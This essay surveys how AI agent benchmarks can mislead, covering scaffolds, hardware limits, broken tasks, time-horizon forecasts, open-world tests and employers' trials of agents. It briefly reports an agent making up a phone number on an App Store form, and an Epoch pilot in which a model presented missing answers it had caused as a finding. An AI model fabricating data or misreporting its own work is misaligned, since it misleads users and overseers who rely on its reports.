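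METR tested Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. It compared their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR then resampled its results and recalculated the horizons to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably a little worse, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

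Some of the failures in the company scaffolds happened because the scaffolds were designed for use with a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a nonexistent user. METR also had to correct its own grading, because the scoring code had rejected some right answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks. It considered whether Claude Code needed more tokens, but giving it four times as many barely changed the result.

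The two findings are compatible. Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, but no better in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct scaffold. This suggests that CORE-Agent suited the model badly and that Claude Code had no general advantage. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each company's scaffold with whichever of its own two was stronger for that model. An evaluator who tries a few scaffolds with each model is less likely to be misled than one who uses the same scaffold for all models. But METR tested only two models, on its own tasks, and its result can't rule out moderate differences between scaffolds.

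### Memory, time limits and broken tasks

The computer an agent runs on can also change its score. Anthropic measured this effect in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), using Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had treated those amounts as strict limits and shut down any task that exceeded them, even for a moment. Up to 6% of tasks failed for technical reasons, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

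Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with six resource limits. Between the strictest setting and no limit, technical failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the score rose by six points. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes, and the score hardly changed because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, agents could use methods that had been impossible under tighter limits, such as installing large software packages, which made the test easier.

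The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than three points unless both agents ran under the same documented conditions. That rule is sensible at the top of a leaderboard, where agents are often only a few points apart, but hardware differences of this size could not explain a jump like the one on CORE-Bench.

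Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, released in May 2026, fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Some relied on outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release, and others allowed too little memory or time for a valid solution. In one task, the instructions specified one database query language but the tests required another. The score of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose by 12.1% after the fixes, so this benchmark had also understated agents' abilities.

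Repairing the faulty tasks raised scores but barely changed the order of the agents. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), compared 19 agents before and after the repairs and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. By contrast, a change of scaffold on CORE-Bench reversed the order of two models. A mismatched scaffold is therefore more likely to mislead someone choosing between agents than a moderate number of broken tasks, but both are a concern when measuring how much agents can do.

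Later in 2026, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave agents eight hours for each task. Developers can now tell from its version numbers whether they need to rerun their agents, only regrade the old answers, or do neither. This makes it harder to mistake a fix to the test for progress by agents, which is a risk when a benchmark changes several times a year.

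### A study of people using an agent

Even a perfectly run benchmark doesn't measure how much an agent helps a person. Nadgir and colleagues tested how much one helps in a small randomised experiment. Five coauthors tried to reproduce one result per paper from a set of 20 machine learning and social science papers. Each did five papers with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and five without any generative AI. The 50 sessions were limited to three hours each, and nobody worked on a paper they had helped to select.

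Sessions without the agent took an estimated 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true difference may be larger, since five of the 25 manual sessions reached the time limit and no session with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did the whole job alone once the person had started it. In the other six, the person had to step in, sometimes with a small suggestion and once to redirect the agent after major errors.

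This experiment is more direct evidence of usefulness than any CORE-Bench score, but it comes from five people who had a stake in the study and knew when they were using the agent. All had master's degrees in data science and experience of this kind of work, so the result may not hold for other researchers. The machine-learning papers had won awards and may have had better code than most, and the experiment included only papers whose code would probably run in under 45 minutes. It also measured speed and not correctness, because the only answer to check against was the one in the paper, which may be wrong.

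## What the argument means for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters often predict AI progress by extrapolating from past benchmark scores. If those scores can mislead, so can the forecasts, but the size of the error depends on what has gone wrong, and each possible problem needs its own evidence. Today's scores may be too high, scores may be rising faster than the ability they measure, or ability may be rising as fast as scores while agents' usefulness in real work rises more slowly.

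### How an error in the scores moves a forecast

Kapoor and colleagues note that policy analysts, industry leaders and safety organisations widely cite METR's time-horizon graph as evidence of rapid progress. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

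Suppose a forecaster wants to know when agents will manage a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes about 2.6 doublings, since log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 9.5 months, so the forecast is September 2027.

If the real horizon is only a quarter of the measured one, agents need two more doublings, which take 7.2 months, and the date moves to April 2028. If measured horizons are too long by a constant factor c and double every d months, the date moves back by d × log₂(c) months. The growth rate stays the same because every measurement is divided by the same factor. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a tenfold overstatement delays the forecast by only about a year.

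The line tilts only if the error changes over time. If the overstatement itself doubles every g months, real horizons gain 1/d − 1/g doublings a month instead of 1/d. The table applies this to the 167-hour forecast:

| Error in the measured horizon | Real doubling time | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | September 2027 |
| Four times too long, constant | 3.6 months | April 2028 |
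| Four times too long now, doubling every year | 5.1 months | November 2028 |
| Four times too long now, halving every year | 2.8 months | December 2027 |

A constant error delays every milestone by the same 7.2 months, while a growing one delays distant milestones more than near ones.

None of this establishes whether a horizon measured on software tasks applies to other work. In their survey of long, realistic tests, Kapoor and colleagues report that agents' horizons are 10 to 100 times shorter when they operate a computer by sight than when they work with text. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, computer use would trail text-based work by one to two years. But computer use could improve at a different rate, which would change the lag.

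### How reliable the time-horizon trend is

Any errors in METR's human completion times carry over to the horizons. A forum user, ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons changed more. If the human times are wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which shifts a forecast by about four months. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raises horizons by 28–47%.

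ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, because more skilled people finish sooner. That would understate the newest models' horizons most, so the real trend would be steeper than the published one and the doubling time shorter.

METR's method also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the older trend may reflect this easier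 range rather than faster progress. The best models had passed that range by early 2025, so it can't explain the growth since then.

METR began to run out of hard tasks, which is the more pressing problem. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an updated set of tasks, and the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error. But Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress.

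### Errors that grow and errors that shrink

Training is the most likely reason that benchmarks would increasingly overstate AI progress. AI companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that a program can check, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for this kind of training. Harbor, a leading platform for testing agents, is also a training platform. This training can raise a model's benchmark scores even if the model never sees the test questions, because the training tasks may closely resemble them. If companies do more of it every year, the gap between scores and general ability will grow every year.

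Some indirect evidence supports this. Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems in a setup that recent training has not focused on. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so Epoch could easily have missed a change. The pattern also doesn't prove that scores are inflated. A model that trains on programming may simply get better at programming, and the mistake would then be to assume that it improved equally at everything else.

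Other errors lower agents' scores more as agents improve. Faulty grading, as on CORE-Bench, affects the strongest agents most. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to run into a CAPTCHA or a rate limit, and they cost more to run, so a fixed budget cuts off more of them. Simple retries also raise scores less once a model solves most problems on the first try. The net effect could be to make the slope either steeper or shallower.

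### Average and best-case performance

In 2024 the Princeton group complained that unreported spending made agents look better than they were. In a May 2026 paper on open-world evaluations, which Siegel did not co-author, Kapoor and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that benchmark budgets are too small to show what agents can do. They point to a C compiler that Claude agents built for Anthropic at a cost of about $20,000. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks on that scale would be too expensive to run.

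Both complaints can be right, because they concern different questions. Suppose an agent succeeds at a hard task in 5% of attempts, and a program can check the result. The agent would score 5% on a benchmark that allows one attempt, but a team that pays for 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. The first figure is useful to a customer who can pay for one attempt, and the second to a government that wants to know whether anyone with enough money can now do the task. Comparing one agent's 92% with another's 5% without mentioning the budgets would still be misleading, which was the group's point in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues now recommend reporting a measure such as success per dollar next to any best-case result.

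Forecasts should separate the date when some agent first does a job, which depends on best-case performance, from the date when companies can rely on agents for that job, which depends on average performance and cost. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. A forecaster who uses an accuracy curve to predict when agents will be widely used will therefore tend to pick too early a date, even if the curve is correct.

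### An app and two research questions

The group runs open-world evaluations to look for best-case performance. Each one tests an agent on one or a few long, real tasks. People can step in when something irrelevant blocks the agent, and the group judges its work by reading it closely instead of scoring it automatically. The project, called CRUX, has published two of these evaluations.

In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The programming was easy by design, but the agent also had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and take the app through review. It succeeded after one avoidable intervention, when it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. It also made up a phone number for the review form. The run cost about $1,000. Development cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple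 had finished its review.

One success with a simple app proves that an agent can do the task, but it is little evidence of how often an agent would succeed. It was still enough reason for the group to tell Apple about the result four weeks before publishing, because cheap automatic submissions could flood the App Store with spam.

The second test produced a much worse result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in August, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two human-written papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. The agents therefore could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors knew the questions well enough to judge the work. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in API credits, additional computing credits and full web access.

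The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, rating them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Their own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds.

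Both agents finished with more than half of their API credits unspent, so small budgets don't explain this failure. To check whether a poor scaffold might explain it, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw nearly all the same problems.

The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written the work, may have preferred their own approach. The human authors had also spent months on their questions, and the study didn't test what a good researcher could produce in six days. Such low ratings are hard to explain by bias alone, but newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The team planned follow-ups with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

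METR has found a similar weakness. Its November update included tasks that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

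### Faster research without independent research

An agent that can't run a research project may still speed one up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment covered one task with an easily measured result, so it captures the engineering side of research but not the choice of what to study.

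METR has also estimated the effect on a whole company. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its findings, capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. The confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

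The public case for this relies heavily on an index that combines benchmark scores, so the earlier arithmetic applies. Scores that were always too high by the same factor could not create a false appearance of acceleration, but a growing bias could, for instance if Anthropic had trained its recent models more heavily on benchmark-like tasks. METR had other evidence, including internal data on training and interviews with staff, but outsiders can't weigh most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

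### Forecasts that proved too low

Forecasts based on benchmarks can be too low, though people who distrust benchmarks may expect them to be too high. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, predicted too little progress for 2026. In January of that year, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours, with 15 and 40 as the 20th and 80th percentiles.

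Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take that number literally because its margin of error was wide, but found it convincing that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 METR software tasks thought to take a person more than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

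METR's November figure of 27 hours is closer to the January forecast than to the revision. A 12-hour horizon that doubled every 3.6 months from February would have reached about 70 hours by then. At the same rate, a horizon of 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, would have reached about 30. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't show which forecast was better. It does show how much a forecast can depend on a single noisy measurement near the top of a benchmark.

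Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will stay meaningful for much longer tasks. One person has to hold a one-hour debugging job in mind all at once, but a team can divide a year-long project into pieces that take a few weeks each. If the division worked perfectly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks the division probably won't be perfect, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task. In the post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%, and saw no solid trend that ruled it out.

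### Results from real work

Some of the best evidence of how useful agents are comes from employers that tested them on their own work. Epoch AI gave agents tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as it would an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but the work on every task would still have had to be rejected or revised. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's index of benchmark results, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that they didn't meet the employee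 standard either.

This test can also understate progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An average over the remaining tasks leaves out work that agents already do.

The writer Ramez Naam makes the most direct case that the trend itself is too steep. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the time horizons implied by benchmark trends were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, real-world use would trail the forecasts by about a year and a half. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four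 months is a short period for judging a trend. The benchmark horizons were also extrapolated from a general capability index rather than measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

Software development offers evidence on both sides. In the July 2026 post "Rewriting Bun in Rust", Jarred Sumner described translating about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. That is far beyond a 27-hour task, but it is also unusually well specified, because the old program defines what the new one has to do. Cotra had already judged in March that agents could handle more than a hundred hours of such work.

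Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Agents may write code as well as their benchmark scores suggest, but people still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users for it. A forecast of economic effects has to include the speed of those steps, which coding benchmarks don't measure.
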